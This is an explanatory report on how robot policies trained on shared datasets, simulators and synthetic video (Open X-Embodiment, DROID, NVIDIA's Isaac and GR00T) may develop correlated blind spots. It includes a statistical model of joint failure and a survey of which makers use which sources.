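# Shared robot datasets, simulators and synthetic data as sources of correlated blind spots

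## What is a shared blind spot, and when does it make different robots fail alike?

Many robots use a policy, a trained model that turns camera images, joint readings and instructions into movements. A policy has to generalise from its training examples, whereas a conventional factory arm repeats a motion that an engineer programmed. Training examples are expensive to collect, so competing companies and laboratories often draw on the same few sources. These include pooled datasets of recorded robot work, such as Open X-Embodiment and DROID; simulators, such as NVIDIA's Isaac Sim; and world models, such as NVIDIA's Cosmos, which generate video of what might happen next. If one of these sources leaves out a situation, that situation may be missing from the training of many robots.

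Those robots will not necessarily fail together. A maker may have filled the gap with its own data, and two unreliable robots will sometimes fail in the same place by chance. Telling these cases apart requires some understanding of how training works and an exact definition of "fail alike".

### How a policy is trained

The most direct method is imitation. A person steers the robot by remote control (teleoperation), often by moving a matching arm that the robot's arm follows, while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's commands. Training adjusts the policy until, given a recorded image, it outputs roughly the command the operator gave.

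Policies trained by imitation are weak in situations that operators do not demonstrate. Operators mostly succeed, so the recordings contain few slips and few recoveries. When the policy makes a small error, the arm moves to a position missing from the recordings, the next command is worse, and the errors compound. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the known bound. If the policy errs with probability ε per step in the states an expert visits, the gap between its performance and the expert's over a task of T steps can grow as T²ε, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the gap. The remote-control equipment also affects the recordings, because its delay, camera view and mapping of hand motion to arm motion all shape what the operator does.

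Trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning) needs no operator. The simulator's physics engine computes the motion, contact and friction that result from each command. A reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring commands more likely. Falls damage no hardware, and thousands of simulated robots can practise in parallel, fast enough to produce a walking policy for a four-legged robot in minutes. Developers usually add domain randomization, varying settings such as friction or lighting during training so that the policy still works when the simulator's values are somewhat wrong. According to *Physical AI*, legged robots trained entirely this way now routinely walk in the real world without further training. Manipulation typically still needs some real data, because contact, deformation and vision differ between the simulator and the real world.

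A third body of training data comes from video. Egocentric video, filmed by a camera that a person wears, shows hands doing many different tasks. It records the hands' movement but not the command or force that produced it, so developers must estimate the hand's pose and convert it into robot motion. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes EgoScale, a project that used 20,854 hours of egocentric video, about 50 hours of human recordings made with gloves and robot-like wrist cameras, and about 4 hours of robot data. Robot data made up roughly one hour in 5,000, yet task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000.

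The video can also be synthetic. In DreamGen, a method that *Physical AI* reviews, developers adapt a video generator to a particular robot, generate clips of that robot doing new tasks, and use another model to infer the actions between frames. One humanoid learned 22 new behaviours this way, although its operators had recorded only one pick-and-place task in one setting.

In practice, developers mix all of these. NVIDIA says it pretrained GR00T 1.7 on about 32,000 hours of real demonstrations and egocentric video, plus about 8,000 hours of simulated practice. GR00T 1.7 is an open vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a model pretrained on images and text. Robot makers adapt it to their own machines through post-training, which is further training on data for a particular robot or task. A maker that starts from such a model inherits any gaps in its pretraining data, unless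 the post-training happens to fill them.

### Blind spots

A blind spot is a kind of situation in which a policy fails because its training sources omitted or misrepresented that situation. The term doesn't cover failures caused by a worn gear or a lost network packet. Earlier work on agents trained in simulation used it in a narrower sense. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving simulator that contains roads, turns and stops but no emergency vehicles. On a real road, a car trained there will confidently keep driving beside an ambulance when it should pull over.

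Many real situations can look identical to the agent. Under their formal definition, a simulator state is a blind spot if the action learned for it is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that the agent cannot tell apart from it. For example, the agent may see a road with an ambulance and a road without one as the same state, although they call for different actions, and more practice in the same simulator will not teach it to distinguish them. A long run of acceptable behaviour does not prove that a state is safe either, because the real situation in which the action is unacceptable may not have come up yet.

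The broader sense of "blind spot" includes a robot whose cameras register the ambulance but whose training data held no example of how to respond to it. This gap is easier to close because it only takes more data of the right sort, while a policy that lacks the relevant input needs a new sensor or a new representation. Two makers who use the same dataset share its missing examples, but they may not lack the same inputs, since one may have fitted a force sensor that the other didn't.

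### Where a simulator goes wrong

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and how it performs on a real robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this gap from the differences between the two environments that cause it. The distinction matters because a simulator can be inaccurate without making the policy perform worse on the real robot. For example, if a policy works across a wide range of friction values, a wrong friction value in the simulator doesn't reduce its performance.

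*Physical AI* sorts the causes into four kinds, which call for different repairs.

Dynamics errors concern what happens when the robot acts. The monograph describes a hypothetical fleet of mobile robots opening drawers in office kitchens. At one site the pulls keep stalling, although the approach and the grasp look correct. In a rebuilt simulation of the scene, the drawer opens without trouble. Measurements with a force-sensing gripper then show that the pulls stall because the real drawer has a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated one lacks. The way to find such errors is to replay identical commands in simulation and on the hardware.

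Observation errors concern what the sensors report. Real depth cameras lose readings on shiny or transparent surfaces, while many simulators compute depth from perfect geometry. A policy may then choose the right action but carry it out in slightly the wrong place.

Coverage errors arise when training omits objects, layouts or starting positions that the robot will meet. The missing ambulance is an example, at least when the car could have seen it. Average scores can hide these errors, so evaluators have to break results down by condition.

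Errors in the success criterion are the easiest to overlook. A simulator may count a plug as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though it would fall out of a real socket. The policy then learns to reliably push the plug to that depth, whether or not it would stay in.

People fall under more than one of these headings. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulators usually represent people as simplified agents with set motion patterns and basic reactions. A policy can come to rely on that predictability. The four-part scheme is meant for simulators, but two of its headings also apply to recorded data with little change. For example, a demonstration dataset can omit left-handed scissors or show every kitchen from the same camera height.

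### An exact meaning for failing alike

Take two policies, A and B, and let x stand for a situation drawn at random from those the robots meet in use. In situation x, A fails with probability a(x) and B with probability b(x). These are probabilities because x never describes everything: sensor noise and the exact starting position vary, and some policies choose their movements partly at random. Suppose that once x is fixed the two fail independently. The chance that both fail in x is then a(x)b(x), and averaging over all situations gives

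P(both fail) = E[a(x)b(x)] = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(a, b).

The product of the two policies' failure rates is the rate at which they would fail together by chance alone. The covariance is the actual rate of joint failure minus this chance rate. It is positive when situations that are bad for A also tend to be bad for B, which is what correlated failure means.

The formula comes from research on software for aircraft and nuclear plants, where engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate teams are not enough to make failures independent. In their example, two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the condition is random. Each coin lands tails half the time. Neither influences the other,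 but both land tails in 26% of tosses instead of 25% because they share the same condition. Programs likewise fail together more often when some inputs are harder than others than they would if their failures were independent. Independence holds only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

The effect can be large. In one of their hypothetical populations of programs, a majority vote among five programs cut the failure rate about a hundredfold. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have cut it more than a hundred-thousandfold.

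Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the processes to differ, which is a closer analogy to robot makers with different data. The excess term then becomes the covariance in the formula above, which can be negative. If what is hard for one process is easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than if they failed independently. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, give both derivations compactly.

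When the formula is applied to robots instead of programs, its assumption of independence within x is plausible only if x is described in enough detail. If x is just "open a kitchen drawer" and some drawers have dampers, A's failure makes it more likely that the drawer has a damper, and therefore that B will fail too. The formula would then understate joint failure. Describing the drawers in more detail moves this dependence into the covariance, where it can be measured.

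### A worked example

Suppose two robots each fail in 5% of situations. If every situation carries the same 5% risk for each robot, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of situations.

Now suppose that both training sets lack the same 4% of situations, and that each robot fails in 90% of those. These failures make up 3.6 percentage points of each robot's 5% failure rate. The remaining 1.4 points are spread over the other 96% of situations, where each robot fails about 1.5% of the time. Both robots fail in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the missing situations, which contributes 0.04 × 0.81 = 3.24% to the joint failure rate. The other situations add only 0.02%. The two robots therefore fail together in about 3.3% of cases, some 13 times the chance rate, although each still fails 5% of the time overall. If A has just failed, B would fail in the same situation with a probability of about 65%.

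Whether the robots fail alike depends on how much their gaps overlap. In the table below, each robot still fails 5% of the time, and each gap covers 4% of situations.

| Where the failures fall | Both fail | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly, no gaps | 0.25% | 1 |
| Both robots have the same gap | 3.26% | 13 times |
| The gaps share 1% of situations | 0.91% | 3.6 times |
| The gaps do not overlap | 0.12% | half |

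The last row shows Littlewood and Miller's negative covariance, which arises here simply because the two makers miss different things. The failure rates also depend on where the robots work. In a household where the missing situations make up a fifth of daily life instead of 4%, each robot fails about 19% of the time and both fail about 16% of the time.

### The same situation, not the same moment

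Two robots in separate kitchens "both fail" in a situation if each would fail when placed in it, even if they encounter it a year apart. In a nuclear plant, by contrast, two protection programs receive the same emergency at the same instant, so correlated failures there are also simultaneous. A faulty software update or a cloud outage can stop a whole fleet of robots at once, but a blind spot causes a failure only when a robot encounters the situation. Those failures would cluster in time only if the situation arose for many robots at about the same time, for example because a retailer changed its packaging and the new boxes reached every warehouse in the same week.

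Correlation changes who bears the failures and whether a second robot helps, but not the average number of failures. A thousand attempts by robots with a 5% failure rate produce fifty failures on average, whether or not the robots share a blind spot. But if every brand learned from the same simulated drawer, a household with soft-close drawers cannot solve its problem by switching brands, and a second robot is a poor check on the first. In research on automated decisions, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Bommasani and colleagues, uses the term "outcome homogenization" for the first effect, meaning the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker.

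### A gap in the data, or a hard problem?

A positive covariance does not show that a shared source caused the failures, because some situations are hard for any robot. A clear glass on a glass shelf defeats many depth cameras regardless of who trained the policy, whereas a soft-close drawer may be hard only for robots that have not practised on one. Both situations can raise a(x) and b(x) together, so we cannot distinguish them using the formula alone.

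The software experiments show how often programs can fail together even when separate teams write them. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently and ran each on a million test cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) recounts that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Even so, systems that took a majority vote among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Robots may likewise fail together without sharing a source, so those that do share one should be compared with equally reliable robots that don't, rather than with a baseline of zero covariance.

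In the earlier example, suppose that one of the four percentage points of missing situations is hard for every robot, and the other three are hard only because the shared dataset omits them. Two robots trained on separate data, with separate omissions, would still both fail in 0.91% of cases. Sharing the dataset accounts only for the increase from 0.91% to 3.26%, so a study that compared 3.26% with the chance rate of 0.25% would overstate the effect of sharing the dataset.

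Outside robotics, Bommasani and colleagues found direct evidence that sharing training data makes systems fail the same individuals more consistently on standard tests of algorithmic fairness. The results were mixed when systems shared a pretrained model instead, and they depended considerably on how the model was adapted. A corresponding experiment on robots would hold overall failure rates equal and vary only the shared source, or add the missing situation to one policy's training and not to the other's. If the first policy then handles the drawer and the second still stalls, the gap in the training data caused the failure.

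## Which datasets, simulators and generators do robot makers share?

Measuring how a shared source affects robots' failures requires comparing robots that use it with robots that don't, and both kinds exist. University researchers and several Chinese laboratories train largely on the same public recordings, which they list in their reports. The best-known American companies rely mainly on data they collected themselves. Both groups also use NVIDIA's simulators and models, although a company's place on NVIDIA's partner list does not show that it used them to train any robot it sells.

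### The public recordings

Open X-Embodiment combines recordings from many laboratories and many kinds of robot, while operators recorded DROID in many buildings with one standard type of arm. The first widely used open policies learned their movements almost entirely from these recordings. Octo, which researchers at Berkeley and other universities released with Google DeepMind in 2024, trained on about 800,000 recorded episodes from 25 of the datasets in Open X-Embodiment. OpenVLA, released later that year, trained on 970,000 episodes from the same pool. If a situation is missing from the whole pool, neither policy's training data included a robot dealing with it.

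OpenVLA also shows that a list of training datasets can overstate how much two models have in common. Its developers initially gave DROID a tenth of the training mixture, but the model remained poor at predicting DROID's actions, so they removed the dataset for the last third of training. OpenVLA therefore has far less in common with a policy trained mainly on DROID than the list alone would suggest.

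Developers still use the public recordings in 2026. The *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026), on a policy from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, lists six open-source collections of robot movements: Open X-Embodiment, DROID, Bridge V2, AgiBot, RoboMIND and Galaxea. These make up only 26.88% of the training mixture. Most of the rest is material for spatial reasoning and perception (43.42%) and videos of people at work without recorded actions (18.95%). But the public collections matter most for learning to turn what the robot sees into movement, because they are the part of the mixture that contains robot actions.

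*UniWAM*, published in October 2026, describes a policy trained on DROID, Bridge, Fractal, AgiBot World and RoboCOIN, a newer set of two-armed recordings. Its developers also used the synthetic dataset InternData-A1 and two collections of egocentric video, EgoVerse and EgoDex.

Comparing such lists by name misstates how much data they share. Bridge and Fractal are both parts of Open X-Embodiment, and both had large weights in the training mixtures for Octo and OpenVLA. UniWAM therefore shares recordings with those older policies even though it doesn't list Open X-Embodiment as a source. iFLYTEK lists Bridge V2 and Open X-Embodiment separately, so counting names would count some recordings twice.

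### Makers that collect their own data

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, used the public pool sparingly from the beginning. Its first policy, π0 (2024), trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. Only 9.1% of the mixture came from Open X-Embodiment, Bridge V2 and DROID, and the rest was the company's own. For π0.5 (2025), the company added about 400 hours from mobile robots working in roughly 100 homes and kept Open X-Embodiment as one of several sources. A later version, π\*0.6, also learns from recordings that competitors don't have, of its robots' own attempts and of the corrections operators make when an attempt goes wrong.

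Google DeepMind helped create Open X-Embodiment but built its commercial policies on other data. For the first, described in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), it spent a year recording thousands of hours of demonstrations on its own fleet of two-armed robots. It has disclosed less since then. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a policy small enough to run on the robot itself, describes the training data as "images, text, and robot sensor and action data", which would be true of almost any VLA. Parada's (2026) announcement of the larger policy of the same generation, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, covers the robots the policy controls and the companies that helped, but not the datasets. In November, Google replaced that policy with a version that Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls its most capable VLA.

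Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, reported in 2025 that it had trained the first version of its Helix policy on about 500 hours of its own teleoperation data. In January 2026, Helix 02 added a balance and movement controller trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and in simulation. Figure did not say which simulator it used.

Some Chinese developers also train largely on data from outside the public datasets. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports training on more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories. By comparison, *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that NVIDIA gathered 5,400 hours of robot data from open-source datasets for its newest world model. The older public datasets can therefore have supplied only a small part of Xiaomi's total.

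A policy trained on private recordings can still share a pretrained model with other policies. Physical Intelligence built π0 on PaliGemma, an open Google model pretrained on images and text that anyone else can also build on. Policies built on PaliGemma may all have trouble with whatever it fails to recognise in an image. Evidence from outside robotics on whether shared pretrained models lead to common failures is mixed, so sharing one is a weaker reason to expect such failures than sharing demonstrations.

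### NVIDIA's chain of products

NVIDIA supplies resources for nearly every stage of training, and most are free to download. Isaac Sim is its simulator, and Isaac Lab is its open-source framework for training policies in simulation. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) introduced version 3.0 in November.

Isaac Lab 3.0 lets developers switch between PhysX, NVIDIA's established physics engine, and Newton, an open-source engine that NVIDIA developed with Google DeepMind and Disney Research. Newton can model cables, cloth and hands with many interacting joints. In one benchmark of dexterous manipulation, Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton processed training data up to 2.5 times as fast as version 2.3 with PhysX.

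The choice of physics engine makes it harder to estimate how much robot makers share. Two makers can both use Isaac Lab but train their robots under different physics. A laboratory that has never used an NVIDIA simulator may also compute contact in much the same way as one that has, because one of Newton's solvers is a version of MuJoCo, the engine that Google DeepMind maintains. Makers also fill a simulator with their own scenes and objects, so those who share a physics engine share its errors about friction or contact, but not necessarily flaws in the scenes, such as kitchen drawers that all lack dampers.

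Developers also share Cosmos, a family of world models, which they use to generate training data and as a starting point for robot policies. NVIDIA's *Enhance Robot Learning with Synthetic Trajectory Data Generated by World Foundation Models* reports that the company's researchers generated the synthetic data for GR00T N1.5, an early version of its open robot policy, in 36 hours, and that collecting equivalent data by hand would have taken nearly three months. Cosmos can serve as a starting point for a policy because a model that already predicts how a scene will change needs only further training to output the movements that cause the change.

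Public robot datasets also enter at this stage. All the robot data in Cosmos 3 comes from open-source datasets, and NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a technical summary of Cosmos, lists DROID, Fractal and Bridge among the action formats for single-arm robots. A maker that builds on Cosmos 3 therefore indirectly uses some of the same recordings that Octo was trained on, without downloading them.

NVIDIA trained the first version of its robot policy, GR00T, on egocentric video, real and simulated robot trajectories, and synthetic data, according to its GEAR research team's *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1*. The technical report, *GR00T N1* (2025), lists parts of Open X-Embodiment and an open AgiBot dataset among the real trajectories.

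GR00T 2, which NVIDIA introduced on November 9, 2026, has a different design. It is a world action model, meaning a policy that predicts the coming video frames and the robot's movements together. NVIDIA built it on Cosmos. Because predicting frames requires no record of motor commands, the model can learn from ordinary video of people. Yi (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, a report for the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives NVIDIA's figures for its pretraining:

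| Source | Hours | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric video of people | about 403,000 | 92% |
| Demonstrations with a handheld gripper | 10,000 | 2% |
| Teleoperated robots | 23,500 | 5% |

In a controlled comparison that Yi describes, adding more human video raised the model's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. That gives other developers a strong reason to train on egocentric video. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 training data include 100,000 hours of it that anyone can download, about a quarter of the video in the table. These hours come from a million-hour internal collection, and O'Shei (2026) notes in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that NVIDIA is keeping the other 900,000. If smaller developers adopt the open portion as they once adopted Open X-Embodiment, recordings of human hands will be the main data source that robot makers share.

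The older public robot datasets matter much less to GR00T 2 than they did to GR00T N1. Even if NVIDIA included all 5,400 hours of them that it assembled for Cosmos 3, they would make up less than a quarter of the teleoperation data and just over 1% of the total.

Less visibly, robot makers also share the tools that label their data. NVIDIA's EgoHand model reconstructs the three-dimensional motion of a hand from video, and developers downloaded it more than 40,000 times in its first two weeks. If it wrongly estimates the position of fingers hidden behind a mug, two companies with no footage in common would teach their robots the same wrong grip. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

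### Who uses these products, and for what

Agility Robotics is the clearest example of a company that trains working robots in a shared simulator. Its humanoid, Digit, moves goods for the logistics company GXO and the parts manufacturer Schaeffler. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026) describes how Agility trains Digit in Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, and Agility gave a similar account in 2025. The training teaches whole-body control, which keeps the robot balanced while its arms reach and carry. An error in the simulated physics could therefore affect how Digit handles a shifting load, but we can infer little from it about which objects Digit will fail to recognise.

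There is less evidence for GR00T 2, partly because the model is so new. NVIDIA planned to publish its weights and code only in December. Docca reports that Foxconn is applying it to automation in server manufacturing, Siemens is evaluating it for industrial uses, and Nexuni is testing it on laundry, all as early trials. MicroAGI has given more detail. It post-trained GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables with a robotic arm, using Isaac Lab 3.0 as the training framework and Newton as the physics engine.

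Two other companies use GR00T in their own products. According to Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*, Sereact trains its goods-handling software with GR00T and with Cosmos Transfer, a model that changes the appearance of simulated footage. Bear Robotics is post-training GR00T for warehouse work. Sereact's software runs on arms made by Universal Robots, which did not train the policy, so a buyer comparing two brands of arm could end up with the same policy on both.

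EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says Four Robot Makers Are Adopting Its Simulation Tools* (2026) names the large industrial manufacturers ABB, FANUC, KUKA and YASKAWA. Together they have an enormous number of robots in factories, but their adoption of the tools does not show that NVIDIA's physics now shapes how those robots behave. Rojas describes ABB adding NVIDIA's software to its own planning program so that engineers can simulate an installation before they build it. An arm set up this way may still repeat a motion that an engineer programmed, in which case it has no learned policy that could inherit a blind spot from the simulator.

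Partner lists are even weaker evidence of what a robot maker trains on. NVIDIA names Skild AI, which develops policies for many kinds of robot, as a partner, and The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) includes it among the developers already using NVIDIA's latest technology. This shows that Skild uses some NVIDIA technology, but not what its policies were trained on. Agile Robots plans to sell a humanoid built on GR00T in early 2027, and Parada also thanks it as a partner on Gemini Robotics 2. Inferring training sources from partnerships would therefore link its robots to both GR00T and Gemini Robotics.

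### The evidence, policy by policy

The table grades the evidence for each policy. "Training report" means the developers published a list of their sources. "Maker's statement" means the maker, or a supplier describing the maker's work, named some sources or types of data without a full account.

| Policy | Sources named | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Octo (2024) | 25 datasets from Open X-Embodiment | Training report |
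| OpenVLA (2024) | Open X-Embodiment; DROID for part of training | Training report |
| π0 (2024) | Mostly the company's own data; 9.1% from Open X-Embodiment, Bridge V2 and DROID | Training report |
| *GR00T N1* (2025) | Parts of Open X-Embodiment, AgiBot, own teleoperation, egocentric video, simulated and generated data | Training report |
| π0.5 (2025) | Own data from homes and laboratories, Open X-Embodiment, web data | Training report |
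| Helix 02 (2026) | Figure's own data, human motion data, an unnamed simulator | Maker's statement |
| Digit's whole-body controller (2026) | Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab | Maker's statement |
| iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni (2026) | Open X-Embodiment, DROID, Bridge V2, AgiBot, RoboMIND, Galaxea, human video | Training report |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (2026) | None; only the types of data | Maker's statement |
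| *UniWAM* (2026) | DROID, Bridge, Fractal, AgiBot World, RoboCOIN, InternData-A1, EgoVerse, EgoDex | Training report |
| GR00T 2 (2026) | Cosmos, 100,000 hours of open egocentric video, other video, handheld-gripper and robot data | Maker's statement |
| Skild AI's policies (2026) | NVIDIA technology | Supplier's partner list |

Developers document open research models best, but few of those models control robots that customers have bought. For the control policies most likely to reach factories and homes in large numbers, outsiders mostly have to rely on brief statements from the makers.

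### How far the overlap can be estimated

One simple measure of overlap between two training mixtures takes the smaller of each source's two shares and adds these up over all sources. The score ranges from 0 for mixtures with nothing in common to 1 for identical mixtures. For the robot data of OpenVLA and π0, it is at most 0.091, because all but 9.1% of π0's mixture was private. For the robot data of OpenVLA and Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, it could be anything from 0 to 1, because Google's model card names no datasets. Google's practice with a robot policy it released more than a year earlier suggests a low score, but this is only an inference.

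Even an exact score would not show whether two robots share blind spots, because it measures the recordings they have in common, not the situations missing from both. π0's developers used some of the same data as OpenVLA's, but their own recordings may have filled its gaps. Google and Figure may share no recordings and still both lack recordings of soft-close drawers, if their operators worked in similar rooms.

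Misrepresentation differs from omission because it teaches the policy something false. If a simulator gives every drawer the wrong resistance, a few real examples may not be enough to correct what the policy has learned. For this kind of error, it matters a great deal which tool robot makers share, down to the physics engine and its settings. Figure leaves out these details when it describes its simulated training, and a partner list never includes them.

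## What do Open X-Embodiment and DROID contain, and what do they leave out?

Open X-Embodiment contains more than a million recorded episodes and DROID about 76,000, but these totals are a poor measure of variety. Open X-Embodiment covers many kinds of robot but rather few places, while DROID's episodes were recorded in many places with a single kind of robot.

### Many robots, few scenes

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combines 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories in one file format. The pool covered 22 embodiments, including single-arm, two-armed and four-legged robots. It had grown to more than 70 datasets and two million episodes by the time OpenVLA's developers drew on it in 2024.

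The Franka, xArm and Kuka iiwa arms and Google's own mobile robot account for over 85% of the real episodes in Open X-Embodiment, according to *OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram and colleagues, 2025). The Franka appears in the most datasets and the most visually distinct scenes, but the xArm and Google's robot supply the most episodes. Many of the datasets are tiny. For example, the *OXE-AugE* project page lists 50 episodes for Austin BUDS. Most of the datasets also tie one robot to one fixed environment, so a policy may learn to associate a particular kitchen with a particular arm.

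O'Neill and colleagues used a language model to extract the actions and objects from the written instructions. Most of the skills were forms of picking things up and putting them down, but there were also many rarer ones, such as wiping and assembling. The objects were mostly household items such as appliances, food and utensils. In *DROID*, Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) later counted 217 distinct verbs in the pool but only 311 scenes, or about 4,500 episodes per scene. A scene here is a place the robot works in, and rearranging the objects there does not make a new one.

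Pooling also left some inconsistencies between the datasets. For their own policies, O'Neill and colleagues took one camera view from each dataset and expressed every command as seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening. They did not align the coordinate systems, and the numbers could stand for positions or velocities. The same seven numbers can therefore move two robots in very different ways, and the policy has to infer from the image which convention applies.

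Even so, a robot can learn skills from another robot's recordings. O'Neill and colleagues tested Google's robot on tasks that appeared only in Bridge, a dataset recorded on a small arm called the WidowX. Their largest policy, RT-2-X, succeeded in 75.8% of trials when its training data included Bridge and in 42.8% when it did not. A situation missing from one robot's recordings is therefore less of a problem if another robot's recordings include it.

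### The "Magic Soup"

Few developers train on the whole pool. *Octo* (2024) describes the selection that many later projects copied. Octo's developers removed datasets that had no images, used a different form of control, had low resolution, or seemed too repetitive or specialised. They sorted the rest roughly into more and less diverse datasets and doubled the weight of the more diverse ones. They said the choice of mixture needed more thorough analysis.

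*OpenVLA* (2024) adopted Octo's dataset weights, added a few newer datasets, and kept only recordings of single arms with at least one camera viewing the scene from outside. Programmers call this version the "Magic Soup", and Microsoft researchers reused it for a later model so that they could compare the two models fairly. Khazatsky and colleagues also used Octo's selection, minus one dataset, when they tested DROID against Open X-Embodiment. The policy in *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) was pretrained only on Open X-Embodiment.

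The Bridge, Fractal and Kuka datasets make up 38.7% of OpenVLA's mixture. The table lists the weights of some datasets in the mixture beside Khazatsky and colleagues' counts.

| Dataset | Weight in OpenVLA's mixture | Episodes | Verbs | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 13.3% | 60,100 | 82 | 24 |
| Fractal | 12.7% | 130,000 | 2 | 2 |
| DROID | 10%, later 0% | 76,000 | 86 | 564 |
| BC-Z | 7.5% | 26,000 | 3 | 1 |
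| RoboTurk | 2.3% | 2,100 | 2 | 1 |
| DobbE | 1.4% | 5,600 | 6 | 216 |

The mixture weights follow the size of a dataset more than the variety of its settings. Fractal, with two scenes, has nine times the weight of DobbE, which people recorded with a hand-held tool in 216 scenes. Dropping DROID late in training also removed the dataset with by far the most scenes. Projects that copy the mixture also copy this weighting. The filters create further gaps, because keeping only single-arm data excludes the pool's two-armed data from training.

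### One arm, many scenes

Khazatsky and colleagues created DROID to remedy the shortage of scenes. Thirteen institutions in North America, Asia and Europe used 18 copies of the same setup. Each had a Franka Panda arm with a two-finger gripper, mounted on a wheeled desk, with one camera on the wrist and two on tripods. Over 12 months, 50 people steered the arms with virtual-reality controllers and recorded 350 hours of successful demonstrations.

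At each new scene, the operator entered all the tasks that seemed possible there, and the software picked one at random for each episode to keep operators from favouring easy ones. It also occasionally prompted them to move the cameras, change the lighting, or add and remove objects. After about 20 minutes, they moved to a new scene. Operators placed the tripod cameras in 1,417 different positions, whereas in many older datasets the camera never moves.

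DROID's 86 "tasks" are distinct verbs. Its 564 scenes come from 52 buildings, about 11 per building, and the refrigerator, sink and stove in one kitchen can count as three scenes. The dataset therefore covers far fewer than 564 separate households and workplaces.

Khazatsky and colleagues argue that whether a task has 1,000 or 2,000 episodes matters less than whether it has none or ten. This is reasonable as a measure of coverage, but ten episodes are only about one in 7,600 of DROID's total. A policy may learn very little from them, so a task that appears in DROID can still be a blind spot for policies trained on it.

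Training on a wider variety of DROID's scenes helped policies cope with changes such as unfamiliar objects on the table. Khazatsky and colleagues compared two subsets of 7,362 episodes each, one from the 20 scenes with the most recordings and the other drawn at random from the whole dataset. They mixed each subset with demonstrations of the test tasks before training the policies.

AgiBot World, which the Chinese robot maker AgiBot released after DROID, combines the scale of Open X-Embodiment with DROID's uniform hardware. It has more than a million episodes from about 100 two-armed mobile robots of the same make, some with touch sensors. Its operators worked largely in a facility built to imitate homes, restaurants, shops, offices and industrial workplaces. The dataset therefore covers kinds of work that DROID lacks, though a replica shop will not have all the clutter of a real one.

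### What is rare or missing

The object counts for both datasets come from the words of the instructions, so they don't show how often many kinds of object appear. "Put the cup in the sink" counts as a cup whether the cup is steel or glass, empty or full of hot coffee. Some gaps are therefore documented, while others have to be inferred from the equipment or from how operators worked.

| Rare or missing | Evidence | Basis |
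|---|---|---|
| Outdoor and factory settings | DROID's scene types are all rooms and corridors in homes, offices and similar buildings | Classification of images |
| Heavy or wide objects | DROID's arm lifts about 3 kg and its gripper opens 85 mm | Inferred from the hardware |
| Cables | The cable-routing dataset has a weight of 0.2% in OpenVLA's mixture | Counted |
| Transparent, hot or sharp objects | Bridge includes a knife, but there is no overall count | Inferred |
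| Fingertip force and touch | Not among the signals that DROID lists | List of signals |
| Failed attempts | About 16,000 in DROID, beside 76,000 successes | Counted |
| Recoveries from a slip | No separate label | Inferred |
| Long tasks | DROID's episodes last about 20 seconds on average | Calculated from the totals |
| People and animals within reach | DROID's rules keep the operator out of view | Inferred from the rules |

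The evidence on settings is fairly strong for DROID. Khazatsky and colleagues had an image model sort the scenes into types such as home kitchen, bathroom and office, then checked by hand the ones it labelled "Other" to make sure they had not missed a major category. The types with "industrial" in their names cover places like conference rooms and office kitchens. The corresponding gap in Open X-Embodiment is inferred from the fact that laboratories recorded most of the data on their own premises.

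Most of the recordings that policies use lack touch data, even where a related signal exists. The version of *DROID* that NVIDIA converted in April 2026 includes the torque at each of the arm's joints. This roughly indicates how hard the arm is pushing, but it is a poor guide to whether a wet glass is slipping between the fingers. OpenVLA cannot use joint torque because its only inputs are an image and an instruction. Octo did use a force sensor for one task, inserting a peg, but only when fine-tuned with about 100 new demonstrations.

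Only 27% of Octo's training data includes wrist-camera images, and only 56% includes written instructions. After fine-tuning, Octo often performed better without the wrist camera, which the Octo paper attributes to the shortage of such images in training. The paper also suggests that the shortage of written instructions is why Octo follows a picture of the goal better than a sentence describing it.

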